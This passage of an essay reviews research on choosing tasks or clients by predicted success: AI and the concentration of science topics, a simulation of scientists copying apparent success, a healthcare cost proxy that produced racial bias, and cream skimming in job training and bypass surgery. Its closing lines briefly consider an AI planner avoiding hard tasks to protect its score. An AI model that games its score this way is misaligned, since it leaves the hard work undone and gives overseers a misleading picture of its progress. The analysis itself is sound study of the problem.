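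A second research group found similar concentration with a different method. In *When AI Meets Science*, Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas (2026) started with 227 million works from 46 fields, including the social sciences and humanities. They used a language model to extract the research methods from each abstract, so they could separate papers that used AI from papers that only discussed it. In most fields, the five most common topics among AI-based works accounted for a share of those works about 20 percentage points higher than the equivalent share for other works. The study is not a strict replication, and it used the same database as the earlier one, OpenAlex. But the newer measure doesn't depend on outlying papers, which makes the finding of concentration more convincing.

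*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (Ding, Lawson and Shapira, 2026) analysed more than a million publications and counted work as creative if it was both novel and widely cited. AI papers were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely than others to reach the top tenth. Papers that applied existing AI tools stood out mainly for unusual combinations of earlier knowledge, while papers that adapted AI to a particular problem did relatively better at introducing new concepts. These results are compatible with a narrower range of research overall, since papers can each be original and still be concentrated in the same few areas.

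AI can also draw researchers toward neglected options by supplying the missing data. In July 2021, scientists gained access to hundreds of thousands of protein structures predicted by AlphaFold2, an AI system from Google DeepMind. Before that, working out a structure usually took long, expensive experiments. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that basic research on proteins with no previously known structure then rose by 15 to 40% relative to research on proteins that already had one. They found no such shift in early drug development so far.

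The effect may also change as AI improves. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes two models by the economist Joshua Gans in which AI fills gaps between things scientists already know. In these models, weak or moderate AI makes familiar subjects easier to work on, so scientists do more incremental research. They turn to more novel work only when AI is capable enough. Hao and colleagues mostly studied papers that predate large language models, and they call their results for the newer systems preliminary. Their figures are therefore a poor guide to what scientists will choose with the much stronger systems of 2026.

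### Copying what seems to work

Unlike records of published papers, a simulation can show how good the unexplored alternatives would have been, because its designers know the truth that the simulated scientists are looking for. In *Nothing Deceives Like Success*, Louis and Dubova (2026) ran 2,301 simulations to see what happens when scientists copy the colleagues who appear most successful.

Each simulated scientist ran experiments on an artificial world that contained some regular patterns and a lot of noise. A scientist's theory was a small neural network for predicting the results. Scientists shared data, and those with poorly performing theories were more likely to copy parts of other scientists' theories. In some runs they strongly preferred to copy theories that seemed successful, while in others they copied almost at random.

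The scientists judged a theory by how well it fitted data they had already collected. Louis and Dubova could also test it on new data from the same world. The scientists consistently overrated their theories, even when none of them copied each other. The gap between apparent and actual success grew as the world became more complex, and it was wider when scientists strongly preferred to copy apparent success.

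The preference for copying success improved the worst theories but made the best ones worse. In the bottom quarter, the typical error was 114 with strong copying and 168 with no preference for success. In the top quarter, it was 88 with strong copying and 68 without the preference. The average theory hardly changed. Copying removed bad theories efficiently, but it also made the remaining ones more alike, so scientists had fewer different ideas from which to build better theories.

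Louis and Dubova also let an optimizer adjust the scientists' habits to make their theories look as successful as possible. In six worlds, it settled on having the scientists strongly copy success and use the most complex theories allowed. These theories looked good partly because they could fit noise, but their actual performance got worse.

Of the studies of science discussed here, this is the clearest case of choice by score. It also shows that a useful score can have a hidden drawback. Apparent success was informative enough to weed out poor theories, which might satisfy a planner with routine work to do, but a planner hoping for a discovery would be worse off relying on it. The research agent that learned by reinforcement to propose ideas for training language models had a similar result. Its ideas improved on average, but its best ideas did not clearly improve.

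However, the simulated scientists copied answers rather than questions, and all the questions were designed to be equally difficult. The simulation therefore supports the worry about selecting on apparent success, but it does not test whether such selection favours unfaithful tasks.

*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) includes a simpler simulation of a whole field. In it, as scientists use more AI, they complete more studies, which reduces random error. But the studies also become more alike, so they increasingly share the same mistakes, and fewer of them report that an effect was absent. The field's knowledge is greatest at an intermediate level of AI use. With full automation, it scores 0.56 on a scale where 1 means no error, or 0.76 if scientists report absent effects as they should. The direction of these changes comes from surveys and other data, but the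 exact peak depends on the assumed strength of each change.

### Choosing what to predict

Companies face the same choice whenever they build a system to make predictions, because somebody has to decide what it should predict.

*Problem Formulation and Fairness*, by Samir Passi and Solon Barocas (2019), draws on six months of fieldwork inside a company to describe how its data science team made that decision. One of the company's businesses collected details of people with poor credit who wanted to buy a car, and sold those details to dealers as sales leads. The business wanted better leads. The team could have defined a good lead as someone a dealer would actually finance, but it had too little usable data on dealers' decisions. It came to use a person's credit score as a stand-in for the quality of the lead.

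Passi and Barocas found that people at the company negotiated the definition of the problem as they went along, according to the data, methods and business needs of the moment. The team seldom discussed openly whether one version would be fairer to the car buyers than another. It chose mostly based on the data, although it also cared about whether its models would work. Fieldwork like this shows how a team can adopt a convenient framing without anyone arguing that it is the best one, but a single project can't show how often that happens.

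A case from American healthcare shows that the consequences can be serious. Hospitals and insurers used a commercial algorithm to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. They wanted to reach the sickest patients, but the algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost. Cost is a tempting substitute for need because insurers already record it and sicker people tend to cost more.

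People with equal need can have different costs when their access to care is unequal. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one lives far from a clinic and often goes without treatment. That patient will cost less, so an accurate cost forecast will make them look healthier.

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm*, found this pattern at an academic medical centre. Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. The researchers calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

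The algorithm did its assigned task well. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, a later study of the same problem, notes that the models predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues found the error by comparing the scores with measures of illness.

The remedy was to change the algorithm's target. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that the researchers took their findings to the manufacturer, which confirmed the bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients. Together they built a version that predicted a combination of cost and health, including the number of active chronic conditions, which reduced the bias by more than 80% on one measure. The new target was still a proxy, since patients who rarely see a doctor may have undiagnosed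 conditions.

A hospital may be able to discover such a problem without building a complete system. The later study tested a method for comparing possible targets on a small sample of 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data. It compared total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions, and reported that the method could identify the target that minimized bias. A planner could run a check like this before committing to a framing, provided that someone includes a better target among the candidates.

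The healthcare case shows how much a convenient proxy can leave out, but it doesn't show why the developer chose that proxy. The developer may have chosen cost because the data existed, because cost was easy to predict, or because its customers cared about spending. Only the second reason would make this an example of choosing a task by predicted success.

### Choosing clients who will do well

Job centres and surgeons are more closely comparable to the planner. Both may have some choice over whom to serve, and when their results are published or rewarded, they have a reason to prefer the people most likely to do well. Economists call this selection by expected score "cream skimming".

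In the 1980s and 1990s, the US government funded job training for disadvantaged people under the Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA). It judged local training centres partly by how many participants had jobs, and at what wages, when they left the programme or about three months later. Centres that did well could earn extra money. The centres could serve only a small share of eligible people, which let them choose whom to enrol.

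Suppose that Ana has an 80% chance of finding a job without training and an 85% chance with it, while training would raise Ben's chance from 20% to 40%. A training centre that wants good figures will prefer Ana, because predicted success includes what would have happened anyway. But training adds 5 percentage points to Ana's chances and 20 to Ben's, so a centre that wants to make a difference should prefer Ben.

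James Heckman, Carolyn Heinrich and Jeffrey Smith (2002), in *The Performance of Performance Standards*, examined whether this mattered in practice. They used data from a large trial that had randomly admitted some applicants and turned others away, so they could estimate the effect of the training itself. They found that the government's short-term measures were only weakly, and sometimes negatively, related to the long-term benefits of training. Centres responded to the standards, but the gains or losses in efficiency from cream skimming were small.

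In the earlier model's terms, *r* seems to have been close to zero. People with good job prospects benefited from training about as much, on average, as people with poor prospects. A centre that favoured people with good prospects therefore wasted little of its budget, although it may have been unfair to those it turned away. Ana and Ben show what could go wrong, but the evidence suggests they were not typical.

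Selection also had other causes, and staff didn't always follow the incentive. Heckman, Smith and Christopher Taber (1996), in *What Do Bureaucrats Do?*, studied applications to a single training centre and found that caseworkers tended to favour the least employable applicants, apparently because they wanted to help those most in need even if it lowered the centre's figures. In *The Determinants of Participation in a Social Program* (2004), Heckman and Smith found that differences in who took part often arose before staff made any decision, for example because many eligible people didn't know about the programme. A planner can therefore end up with an easy set of tasks without selecting for ease, as in the example of filtering without a preference. People who care about the aim may also choose tasks that score poorly, which an automated ranking by score wouldn't do.

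One remedy is to adjust scores for difficulty. If a centre received credit only for the improvement over what each person would have achieved without training, it would earn 5 points for training Ana and 20 for Ben, so it would have a reason to choose Ben. JTPA did this in part. The Department of Labor provided a statistical model that states could use to lower the standard for centres with harder clients or weaker local economies, though such a model can adjust only for the differences it includes.

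In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass operations, by hospital and by surgeon. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, which in principle removed the penalty for taking difficult cases, but a surgeon may see risks that the formula omits. Suppose the formula assigns two patients the same 3% risk of death, but the surgeon can see that one is unusually frail and faces an 8% risk. Operating on the frail patient will tend to hurt the surgeon's adjusted score, so the surgeon can protect the score by turning that patient away.

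Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, used national records of older Medicare patients to test for this. They compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in states that published no report cards. They also looked at everyone who had a heart attack, not only those who had surgery. Surgeons can choose whom to operate on but not who has a heart attack, so if report cards only led them to pick healthier patients, results would improve among those who had surgery but not among heart-attack patients as a whole.

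The researchers found that surgeons and hospitals did shift operations toward healthier patients, even though the report cards adjusted for difficulty. Patients became better matched to hospitals, but overall, spending rose and health outcomes got worse, particularly for sicker patients. The researchers concluded that the report cards had done more harm than good, at least in the short run.

Peterson, DeLong and colleagues (1998) reached a more favourable view in *The Effects of New York's Bypass Surgery Provider Profiling*. They found that deaths after bypass surgery among older patients fell faster in New York than in the country as a whole. They also found no sign that more New Yorkers had to leave the state for surgery, as one might expect if local surgeons were refusing difficult cases. But deaths could have fallen partly because the patients who had surgery were healthier. The comparison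 by Dranove and colleagues is better suited to detecting this because it includes people who never had an operation.

Surgeons' own answers suggest that some were selecting patients. In a survey of Pennsylvania doctors by Schneider and Epstein (1996), *Influence of Cardiac-Surgery Performance Reports on Referral Practices and Access to Care*, 63% of heart surgeons said they had become less willing to operate on severely ill patients. Refusing surgery can be right for the patient when the risks outweigh the benefits, and the survey couldn't separate those cases from refusals that protected a surgeon's record.

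The two programmes had different results partly because their scores left out different things. In job training, the people with the best prospects seem to have benefited about as much as anyone else, so choosing them did little to reduce the programme's overall benefit. In heart surgery, the sickest patients did worse after the report cards appeared, even though the published score allowed for some of their extra risk. A planner that adjusts predicted success for difficulty would have a similar incentive to avoid hard tasks if it could detect difficulty that the adjustment missed.
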